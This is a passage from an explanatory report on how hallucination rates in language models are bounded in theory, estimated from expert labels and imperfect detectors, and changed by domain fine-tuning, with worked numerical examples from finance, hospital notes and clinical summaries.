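Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. They varied how often the facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the theory because miscalibration rose too. But the strength of the relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns advise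 against using the bound as an equation to calculate the hallucination rate from the share of facts seen once.

The result may be more useful for choosing training data. Developers often remove duplicates, which turns repeated facts into facts seen once. Miao and Kearns instead repeated as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucinations by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups.

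### Counting new statements

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace calibration with something easier to measure. A model's innovation rate is the probability that it generates a statement that isn't in its training data. If everything in the training data is true, a false statement must be new, so the hallucination rate can't exceed the innovation rate. Das and Srivastava prove that it is usually not much lower either. With probability at least 1 − *d*,

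hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K* ÷ (*d* × *U*))

where *K* is the largest possible number of true statements, *U* is the number of possible statements missing from the training data, and *d* is the accepted risk of being wrong. Suppose there are at most a million true statements and a billion unseen ones, and 30% of a model's output is new. With *d* = 5%, the bracket is 0.98, so there is at least a 95% chance that 29.4% or more of the output is false. More training data doesn't help unless it makes the model innovate less, and neither does giving up calibration.

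The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Since true statements are rare, a new statement would then almost always be false. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for science. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops it for a set of plausible candidates. If each candidate has a 20–50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will make one discovery for every one to four hallucinations. In the paper's experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. For a research model, a high innovation rate could therefore be partly a good sign.

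Das and Srivastava tested their idea on 2,350 short customer reviews. They trained six n-gram models, which generate each word based only on the previous one to six words, and measured the innovation rate, the share of generated texts that were new. They also measured a semantic innovation rate, which counts a text as new only if its cosine similarity to every training text is below 0.95. One human judge and four judge models then assessed the outputs for hallucinations. Both innovation rates closely tracked the hallucination rate according to each judge, though Das and Srivastava show this in graphs and don't report a correlation.

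However, the judges decided only whether a text was, or could be, a review, and nobody checked whether it was true. "The soup was cold" passes even if the restaurant never served soup, so the test measured gibberish more than hallucination as defined here. The close match is also unsurprising. A model that looks at only one previous word writes new nonsense, while one that looks at six mostly copies real reviews, so both rates fall as the model looks at more words.

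The match is unlikely to carry over to large models, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether it does. Large models write fluent sentences that are nearly all new in wording, and many of them are true. The semantic version handles paraphrases better, but a threshold of 0.95 is risky. The sentence about funding in the earlier example had a similarity of 0.98 with its negation, so the false version would count as old. A true statement in very different words would count as new. Most buyers can't calculate either rate, because they don't have the training data.

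Retrieval also complicates the innovation rate, because a correct summary of a new patient's record consists largely of facts that the model never saw in training. Das and Srivastava suggest counting the retrieved documents as part of the data the model has seen. The innovation rate then becomes roughly the share of statements that appear in neither the record nor the training data. This would miss some errors in summaries, because a statement copied from another patient's record in the training data would not count as new.

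### Rates in the long run

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies a game in which an algorithm sees true statements and must produce more. This can be much easier than detection. In the worlds above with at most one false statement, an algorithm that never repeats itself makes at most one error, even though no detector can succeed. Earlier work had shown that if the possible worlds can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors.

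For larger collections of worlds, which can't be numbered this way, Panigrahi and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the long-run share of steps with an error. For every rate above 0% and up to 100%, they construct a collection for which that rate is the lowest any algorithm can achieve. The lowest achievable rate therefore depends on the subject matter, but this result doesn't give a way to calculate it for medicine or law.

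An audit also cannot measure the long-run rate. An algorithm that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has an error rate of 1% after 10,000 steps and 0.1% after a million. Its long-run rate is 0%, although it never stops making errors. Another algorithm could get its first million outputs wrong and still have a long-run rate of 0%.

One observation from the theory that does apply to real audits is that the share of outputs that are wrong can differ greatly from the share of distinct outputs that are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 repeat the same 50 correct statements and the other 50 are each a different false statement. Its hallucination rate is 5% per answer but 50% per distinct statement. In this case, an auditor who removes duplicates before checking would report a rate ten times as high as one who doesn't.

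## Estimating a rate from an imperfect detector

The most direct way to estimate a hallucination rate is to have experts check a random sample of outputs, such as notes written by a hospital's system, and calculate the fraction that contain a hallucination. Adding a detector can make the estimate more precise for the same amount of expert time, but only if somebody measures the detector's errors and corrects for them.

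### Counting by hand

Suppose experts find hallucinations in 10 of 200 randomly chosen notes. The estimate is 5%, but another 200 notes would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could be by chance. Two standard methods work well for small percentages:

- The Wilson interval includes every rate *p* for which the observed 5% is within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) for a sample of *n* notes. Here it runs from 2.7% to 9.0%.
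- The Clopper–Pearson interval ends at the rates that would make the result very surprising. At the upper limit, a sample of 200 has only a 2.5% chance of containing 10 or fewer notes with a hallucination. At the lower limit, it has only a 2.5% chance of containing 10 or more. This interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%.

Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, which makes them a bit wider than necessary. Wilson intervals contain it about 95% of the time on average.

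If the experts check *n* notes and find no hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. At a rate of *p*, the chance of drawing *n* clean notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A sample of 200 clean notes therefore rules out rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence. A vendor would need about 3,000 clean notes to support a claim that its rate is below 0.1%.

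These formulas assume that the checked units are independent. Claims from the same note often aren't, because errors can cluster. Suppose experts check 50 notes of 20 claims each and find 30 hallucinated claims, ten in each of three notes. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 1,000 runs from about 2% to 4%, which is too narrow. A better method is to resample whole notes. Software draws 50 notes at random from the original 50, allowing the same note to be drawn more than once, and recalculates the rate. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results run from 0% to 7%. The lower end is too low, since the experts did find hallucinations, because three affected notes are too few for a good estimate.

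Comparing two models on the same inputs takes fewer labels than comparing them on different ones. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, and experts find hallucinations in 60 of the first model's answers and 45 of the second's. If the models had answered different questions, a gap of 12% against 9% could easily be chance. But suppose 35 of the questions tripped up both models. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the models differ, here 25 where only the first hallucinated and 10 where only the second did:

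(25 − 10)² ÷ (25 + 10) = 6.4

If the models were equally prone to hallucinate, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the difference is statistically significant.

The main problem with counting by hand is the amount of work. To estimate a rate of 5% to within one percentage point, experts would have to check about 1,800 notes.

### Correcting the flagged share

A detector can check every note, but it flags some sound notes and misses some hallucinations. The share it flags is

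flagged share = sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)

The first part is the hallucinations it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the rate gives

rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 17% of a hospital's notes. The corrected rate is 0.07 ÷ 0.70, or 10%. At that rate, 100 out of 1,000 notes contain a hallucination. The detector flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 sound notes, so its precision is 80 out of 170, or 47%.

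The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. It is 3% if the specificity is really 0.85 and 16% if it is 0.95. The same change in sensitivity matters much less because sound notes outnumber hallucinated ones by nine to one. The corrected rate is 11% with a sensitivity of 0.75 and 9% with 0.85.

False alarms matter even more for rarer errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers content that breaks a platform's rules and has a true rate of 0.1%. A judge model with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag nearly twice as much content as actually breaks the rules, and about half of its flags would be wrong.

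Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a calibration set, so a confidence interval has to include their uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this. If *f* is the flagged share of *n* outputs, *r* is the corrected rate, and the calibration set has *S* sound and *H* hallucinated outputs, the standard error is the square root of

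*f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *r*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ *S* + *r*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ *H*

divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The 95% interval is roughly the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity. A detector that catches 10 out of 10 hallucinations then has an estimated sensitivity of 11/12, not a suspiciously perfect 100%.

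With 10,000 notes and a calibration set of 100 sound and 100 hallucinated ones, the standard error in the example is 3.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 2% to 18%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 96% of the variance, so checking more notes with the detector would barely narrow the interval.

Labelling more sound notes and fewer hallucinated ones would help. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, to get rough values for sensitivity and specificity, and then choosing the rest so that

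*S* ÷ *H* ≈ (1/*f* − 1) × √((1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity))

This gives about 3.5 sound notes for every hallucinated one in the example. With 155 sound and 45 hallucinated notes, the standard error drops to 3.3 points. The rule assumes a nearly perfect detector, so it isn't quite optimal here, but the best split (174 and 26) lowers the error only to 3.2 points. In practice, hallucinated notes are usually scarcer than sound ones. At a rate of 10%, experts have to read about 450 notes to find 45 hallucinated ones, and they label about 405 sound notes in the process.

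In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected share almost never did. But the intervals can be wide. When Lee and colleagues used the method to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, the average interval was 18 to 27 percentage points wide, depending on the model.

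It can therefore be better to skip the detector and estimate the rate directly from the labels. Lee and colleagues derive when the corrected estimate has a smaller variance than the direct one, assuming the detector can check unlimited outputs. Under their formula, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected estimate has the smaller variance only when both are at least about 93% for a hallucination rate of 10%, or about 98% for a rate of 2%. None of the seven judge models they tested on chatbot preferences was accurate enough for any rate, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

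The correction also works with clustered data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. To get an interval for the corrected share, it resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time also drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity based on 164 labelled pairs.

### Using precision instead of specificity

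Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, estimated hallucination rates for 11 open models in 30 languages with a different correction:

rate = precision × flagged share ÷ sensitivity

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by sensitivity adds back the missed hallucinations. In the hospital example, 47% of 17% is 8%, and dividing that by 0.80 gives 10%, the same as before. The two corrections always agree if all the figures come from the same population.

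But precision changes with the base rate, the share of outputs that are hallucinated. Suppose the hospital uses the same detector in a department where only 2% of notes contain a hallucination. Out of 1,000 notes, the detector flags 16 of the 20 hallucinated ones and 98 of the other 980, so the flagged share is 11.4% and the precision is 14%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right rate, 0.014 ÷ 0.70 = 2%. The precision formula with the old value of 47% gives 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

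The formula also depends surprisingly little on how good the detector is. Precision and sensitivity both have the number of correct flags on top, so it cancels out, which leaves

rate = flagged share × (hallucinations in the test set ÷ flags in the test set)

So the formula corrects for a detector that flags too many or too few items in the test set, whether or not it flags the right ones.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues estimated that 7–12% of a model's tokens were hallucinated on average, depending on the model. To measure their detector's precision and sensitivity, they had GPT-4 write answers, deliberately insert errors and mark them. For five languages, human annotators also marked the errors in these answers. Rates calculated from GPT-4's markings and from the human ones had a correlation of 0.83, which the researchers take as support for using GPT-4's markings in the other 25 languages.

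This correlation is weaker support than it looks, because both calculations multiply the same flagged shares by a constant for each language, which made a high correlation likely. Both constants also come from answers with inserted errors. If these answers contain more hallucinations than ordinary ones, as they probably do, the estimated rates are too high. Comparisons between models in the same language are somewhat safer, because the same constant applies to all of them.

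### Combining a detector with random labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from a random sample of the outputs in question, which experts label and the detector also checks. The detector then checks a much larger set without labels. In its basic form, the estimate is

rate = flagged share in the large set − (flagged share in the sample − hallucination rate in the sample)

The bracket measures how much the detector overcounts. Suppose 500 notes have human labels, and the detector from the earlier example flags 85 of them (17%), but only 50 (10%) contain a hallucination, so it overcounts by seven percentage points. If it also flags 17% of the large set, the estimate is 10%.

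*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of such estimates. With 500 human labels and a very large unlabelled set, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points. The 500 labels alone would give 1.34, so adding this detector makes the estimate slightly less precise. This happens because the detector's false alarms vary by chance from sample to sample, and the basic method gives every flag full weight.

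A tuned version gives the flags less weight:

rate = hallucination rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share in the large set − flagged share in the sample)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the basic method. When the unlabelled set is very large, the best λ is the hallucination rate among flagged notes minus the rate among unflagged ones. Here that is 47% − 2.4%, or about 0.45. The tuned estimate has a standard error of 1.11 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 730 labels, so the detector saves about 230.

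The tuned method corrects for an unrepresentative sample. If the detector flagged 19% of the 500 labelled notes but 17% of the large set, the sample probably contained too many bad notes. If 11% of the labelled notes had hallucinations, the tuned estimate with λ = 0.45 would be 11% − 0.45 × 2%, or 10.1%. The basic method would subtract the full 2 percentage points and overcorrect to 9%. The basic method is worse than using the labels alone whenever the best λ is below 0.5, so even a fairly good detector can make the estimate worse if hallucinations are rare.

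The table compares the methods in the hospital example, where the true rate is 10%. The second column assumes 500 random labels and a very large unlabelled set. The last column shows the average estimate if the labels come instead from a test set in which half the notes contain a hallucination.

| Method | Standard error (points) | Estimate from a half-hallucinated test set |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.34 | 50% |
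| Rogan–Gladen | 1.99 | 10% |
| Precision and sensitivity | 1.14 | 19% |
| Prediction-powered, basic | 1.45 | 22% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 1.11 | 30% |

Rogan–Gladen is the least precise method when the labels come from a random sample, but it is the only one that still works when the labelled set has a different base rate. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, while Chen and colleagues prefer the tuned method for its precision. The choice should depend on where the labels come from. A hospital that can label a random sample of its current notes should use the tuned method, and one that has only an old test set needs Rogan–Gladen.

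Neither method gains much from a poor judge. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict whether people would prefer Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models. Human votes on 10% of the comparisons served as calibration labels. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with the tuned method. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given an interval at most about 26 points wide, so the judges added nothing useful.

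### Detectors that flag nothing

A correction can't recover a rate from a detector that never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI system that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic release gate decided whether each test conversation passed. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The defects in the study include hallucinations, such as invented prices and cart items the customer never ordered, and other errors, such as ignoring a confirmed order.

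When no conversations are flagged, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity − 1, so the estimated rate is zero or negative. Zero flags in 100 conversations put an upper limit of about 3% on the flagged share, but the share of bad conversations could be much higher. If the gate caught 5% of bad conversations and had no false alarms, a flagged share of 3% would mean that 60% of conversations were bad.

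The result isn't good evidence that judge models can't detect such defects, because the scores from the system's judge model weren't connected to the gate. The gate failed a conversation only if the system crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none. Estimating sensitivity therefore requires testing the complete system that produces the flags, not just the judge.

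Human review is also imperfect. Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people label 80 conversations independently. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect. None of the corrections above can account for hallucinations that experts miss, because they all take the experts' labels as the truth.

### Errors that cancel out

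A detector's misses and false alarms can largely offset each other, as with Jev on RAGTruth. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tested four general models that recommended films, toys and local businesses. A recommendation counted as a hallucination if it wasn't in the catalogue. A judge model checked this by comparing each title with eight similar catalogue entries, and one person labelled 201 of the recommendations.

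The judge missed 8 hallucinations (false positives, since "positive" in this audit means that an item is in the catalogue) and wrongly rejected 16 real items (false negatives). It therefore counted 80 hallucinations, while the human found 72. The judge was wrong about 12% of the items, but its estimate of the hallucination rate was only four percentage points too high.

Ravikumar chose this judge because its errors nearly cancelled, which is a sensible criterion for estimating a rate and a better one than the F1 score. A useless rule that treats every title as real had an F1 of 0.78, higher than one of the matching methods. A common text-matching rule had an F1 of 0.86, close to the judge's 0.90, but understated the hallucination rate by 14 points.

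However, the errors cancel only at a similar base rate. The judge caught 89% of the hallucinations and wrongly rejected 12% of the real items. With the same error rates in a catalogue where 2% of recommendations were hallucinated, it would flag about 14% of them as hallucinations.

Ravikumar also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction. For toys, it changed the models' hallucination rates from 49–61% to 44–65%. For films, three of the four corrected rates were negative. Ravikumar attributes this to having only three labelled films that were not in the catalogue, but the negative rates seem to come from a single mistake by the judge. The published figures imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 real films in the sample, a false alarm rate of 2.5%. The correction makes any rate below 2.5% negative, and the uncorrected rates were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%.

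The sampling method probably made this worse. Ravikumar selected items partly by whether an earlier check had found them in the catalogue, and films that weren't in it made up a larger share of the sample than of all the models' recommendations. If that check tended to reject the same titles as the judge, the sample contained too many of the judge's false alarms.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately

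Choosing outputs by the detector's verdict can be very efficient if the analyst weights the results properly. Suppose the hospital labels 250 of its flagged notes and 250 of its unflagged ones. Experts find hallucinations in 118 of the flagged notes (47.2%) and 6 of the unflagged ones (2.4%). Since the detector flags 17% of all notes, the overall rate is

0.17 × 47.2% + 0.83 × 2.4% = 10.0%

The standard error is about 0.97 points, lower than the 1.11 for the tuned method with 500 random labels. Reading more flagged notes helps because their status is the least certain. However, it also means that calculating sensitivity directly from the labels would overestimate it. The detector flagged 118 of the 124 hallucinations in this sample, or 95%, but its true sensitivity is 80%.

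*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) used this kind of sampling to find errors that a detector had missed. GPT-5.4 answered 160 clinical questions from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim against passages from European heart disease guidelines. The study ran this check three times with each of four retrieval set-ups.

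Masimov and colleagues audited all 606 claims that the checker flagged in its first pass, and a clinical expert confirmed the hallucinations. Depending on the set-up, 44.7–50.6% of the flagged claims were hallucinations. Most of the other flags were mistakes by the checker. The rest were for claims that were correct according to another source or followed a different version of the guideline.

To estimate the errors among accepted claims, a second judge rechecked 300 of them and disagreed with 11. The expert then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 were wrong (27.3%) and two of the 89 (2.2%). Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

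(11/300) × 27.3% + (289/300) × 2.2% = 3.2%

with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Simply dividing the five errors by the 100 reviewed claims would give 5%, because the disputed claims are over-represented. Masimov and colleagues write that pooling would overstate the rate about threefold, but on their own numbers the factor is about 1.6.

They call the 3.2% a "miss rate", but it is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, not the share of hallucinations that the checker missed. They estimate from this rate that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims are wrong. Adding the 284 confirmed hallucinations among the flagged claims gives 736, of which the checker caught 39% and missed 61%. The interval for the 3.2% puts this sensitivity between 23% and 75%. The calculation is rough, because the expert judged whether accepted claims were clinically correct, while flagged claims were audited for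 whether they contradicted the guidelines.

On the same figures, about 5% of the flagged and accepted claims combined were hallucinations. The checker flagged 4% of these claims, which is close to the corrected rate, even though more than half of its flags were wrong and it missed most of the hallucinations.

### When the detector's errors change

The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the base rate to change but assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not. Suppose the hospital in the example switches to a new model whose hallucinations are subtler, so the detector's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50. If 10% of notes still contain a hallucination, the detector now flags 14%, and the correction with the old values gives 5.7%. The new model would seem to hallucinate a little over half as often as the old one, although the true rate is the same.

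Calibrating on inserted errors can cause much larger mistakes. In the comparison of natural and inserted contradictions described earlier, GPT-6 Sol flagged 48% of the error-free answers in the natural set but only 12% in the inserted set. If the true rate in real use were 10% and the answers resembled the natural set, GPT-6 Sol would flag about 52% of them. Correcting that 52% with the figures from the inserted set would give an estimated rate of 66%.

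Comparisons between models are especially risky, because a judge can be better at assessing one model's answers than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

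| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared calibration made the error much worse and produced an interval that clearly favoured the wrong model. The judge was nearly useless on Gemma's answers, where sensitivity + specificity − 1 was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but its interval was too wide to be useful. The tuned method got the direction of the difference right, but its interval missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, with an interval, before using a shared correction. But these checks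 can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, they gave no clear warning, yet the shared correction estimated an 8.9-point difference between two models that were almost equally accurate.

The judge's error rates can also vary within one model's outputs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* warns that a correction will be wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on risky or widely seen items than on the items used to validate it. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's rate, and then combining the corrected rates. This requires enough labels in every group, and it doesn't help with groups missing from the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had no labelled pairs of human reviewers, so it had to assume that its judge was as accurate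 on those pairs as on the labelled ones.

Without new labels, an analyst can still work out how large an error would change the conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for three comparisons between versions of an interactive test. If each version's rate could be off by five points, the difference could be off by ten. Only one of the three differences was large enough to keep its sign with an error that large. For one of the others, the Rogan–Gladen correction had already reduced the difference from 11.3 to 3.2 points, with an interval that included zero.

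The safest approach is to calibrate the detector on a randomly chosen, labelled sample of the outputs that the rate is meant to describe, and to label a new sample whenever the model, the detector or the type of document changes. Labels from last year's model can still show whether the detector works at all, but even a few hundred new ones would be a better basis for estimating this year's rate.

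## Experiments comparing specialised and general models

Developers often assume that training a model on text from a field makes it more reliable in that field. The cleanest way to test this is to train copies of one model on such text, then give the original and the copies the same inputs. Comparing finished products is easier, but a medical model and a general one usually differ in size and age as well as training.

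### Training one model on financial text

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, ran such an experiment on financial summaries. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained three more versions:

- The language version learned from about 1,000 examples of financial writing tasks, such as summarising a report or listing its key points.
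- The mixed version learned from the same kind of examples plus 500 questions and answers about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations.
- The volume control learned from 3,500 examples of financial writing tasks, to match the amount of training in the mixed version.

All four versions summarised the same 240 texts. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from 10-K filings, the annual reports that American companies submit to regulators. Half of the texts contained absolute figures, such as amounts of money, while the rest contained only relative figures, such as percentages, or none.

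Li and Liu sorted hallucinations into three levels by how hard they are to detect. An overt hallucination is an invented amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". A covert-explicit one is an invented amount without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". A covert-implicit one is an unsupported claim about quantities that gives no amount, such as "revenue increased". Software used text patterns to find possible hallucinations at each level and checked the matches against the source. The table shows the share of summaries with at least one hallucination at each level.

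| Version | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Language version | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Volume control | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Mixed version | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the mixed version, but the detailed counts (218 of 240) confirm the 90.8%.

Detector errors can't explain the jump in overt hallucinations. Two people labelled a sample of the summaries. Among the summaries they agreed on, the detector caught 87 of 88 overt hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7 of 54 sound summaries. The Rogan–Gladen correction for these error rates lowers the language version's rate from 82.5% to 81% and barely changes the mixed version's.

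The same correction gives a negative rate for the original model, whose true overt rate is probably close to zero. Six of the seven false alarms came from this model's summaries, where the detector flagged amounts that had been copied correctly from filings. According to the detailed counts, the detector flagged 15 of the model's summaries (6.3%, not 5.4%), and 14 of those were of filings that contained amounts.

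The covert rates are much less reliable. The detector missed 34 of 73 covert-explicit hallucinations and 16 of 35 covert-implicit ones. For covert-implicit claims, it only checked whether the source contained the same key word. It would flag a correct paraphrase that replaced "grew" with "increased", but accept "debt increased" if the source said revenue had increased. Li and Liu attribute most of the original model's 17.9% rate to correct paraphrases.

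Their results don't support their warning that counting only overt hallucinations could understate the true rate "by an order of magnitude". A rate can't exceed 100%, so the true rate can be at most 1.2 times an overt rate of 82.5%. For the original model, the three rates add up to 26.6%, about five times the overt rate, but most of those flags were false alarms.

### Calculations and the volume control

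Li and Liu conclude that the kind of training matters more than the amount. More financial writing (the volume control) lowered the overt rate from 82.5% to 64.6%, while the same amount of training with questions and calculations (the mixed version) raised it to 90.8%. But on all 27 synthetic texts checked for this, the volume control repeated one sentence pattern until it ran out of space, which left it fewer chances to invent an amount. Li and Liu accept that this may explain the drop to 64.6%. Because they measure the 26-point gap between the two versions from the same 64.6%, the repetition affects that gap too, although they say it doesn't.

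The results for real filings also count against the idea that calculation training increases hallucinations. On the 10-K excerpts, the mixed version had overt hallucinations in 62 of 80 summaries, fewer than the language version's 72. Its higher overall rate comes entirely from synthetic texts with amounts, where its rate was 95%, compared with 59% for the language version. The experiment also added questions and calculations to the training at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

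The harm from the financial writing examples is much clearer. On texts without absolute figures, the original model invented an amount in one of 120 summaries, while the language version did so in 96.7% and the mixed version in 90%.

### Memorised amounts

The trained versions often inserted the same few amounts regardless of the text. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the language version's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the mixed version's. The original model never produced either. One filing gave 142% growth in data centre revenue but no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%, while the language version's summary gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million.

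Li and Liu call this template injection. Some of their counts are too high because their list of templates includes "operating cash flow of USD", which can come before a correct amount. On synthetic texts with amounts, all 80 of the language version's summaries contained a template from the list, but only 47 had an overt hallucination.

Memorised amounts are easy to catch by comparing figures with the source. Semantic entropy would probably miss many of them, because a model that inserts "USD 1011 million" every time will give consistent answers. Li and Liu didn't test this, since they generated one summary per text with no randomness. For a simple check that doesn't need the source, they suggest looking for amounts that recur in more than 10% of outputs on unrelated inputs.

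The experiment shows that fine-tuning can cause severe hallucination, but not that it usually does. It used one small model and at most 3,500 training examples, many of them synthetic, and none taught the model to leave out an amount that the source didn't give. Larger models or more varied training data could give very different results. A developer could easily overlook the problem, because a model can improve at one task while getting worse at another. In a small test with ten examples per task, the language version's average score for listing key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5, while its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6.

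Comparing answers with a reference can also miss invented details. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on questions and answers about a software library. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with reference answers and rated 44% as correct, 38% as correct with extra details and 18% as wrong. The model's answers averaged 86 words and the reference answers 48. A reference answer can't show whether details it doesn't mention are true, so some of the 38% may contain hallucinations. They didn't report how the model did on this test before fine-tuning, so the 18% doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped.

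### Training a model to prefer supported statements

Specialised training can also reduce hallucinations. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had Llama-3.1-8B write discharge instructions from notes on a patient's hospital stay. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate instructions written by clinicians, with a method that works in four steps:

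1. The model writes a summary.
2. A detector marks statements that the notes don't support.
3. The model revises those statements, and the detector checks again, until it finds nothing more or reaches a fixed number of rounds.
4. Training on pairs of original and revised summaries makes the model more likely to write the revised kind.

After the last step, preference training, the model can write summaries without the detector. Clinicians who didn't know which version had written each summary then counted the hallucinations.

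| Version | Unsupported | Contradicted by the notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Trained to imitate clinicians | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Original model with detector-guided revision | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Training the model to imitate clinicians nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, while preference training roughly halved it. The increase probably occurred because clinicians know things about a patient that aren't in the notes the model receives, so a model that imitates their instructions learns to include such details even when it has no source for them. The same explanation could apply to the financial summaries if the training examples taught the model to always include a cash flow figure.

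The improvement from preference training is somewhat uncertain, even though the clinicians counted hallucinations carefully. The published quality scores are consistent with a test of only about 20 summaries per version. Even if hallucinations occurred independently, two equally good versions would differ by as much as 29 hallucinations against 15 about 5% of the time. The table also shows the result from the better of two detectors for each method, which favours the new methods. However, preference training also reduced the count for two smaller models, from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B, though only one clinician counted these.

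The lower count probably doesn't come from leaving out useful content, since the clinicians' average relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5. However, preference training reduced only unsupported statements, not contradictions. GPT-5, without special training, produced 36 hallucinations on the same task. Its summaries were rated more relevant (4.08) than those of any version in the table, so it may simply have included more information.

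This result is more convincing than one measured by a detector alone because clinicians did the counting. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reports that preference training cut the hallucination rate of a very small model from 85.5% to 37.7%, but both figures came from its own detector, so some of the drop could be due to hallucinations that the detector missed. On biomedical claims, a detector trained on general text had an F1 of only 0.52, and the paper's biomedical detector reached 0.63.

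### Finished medical models

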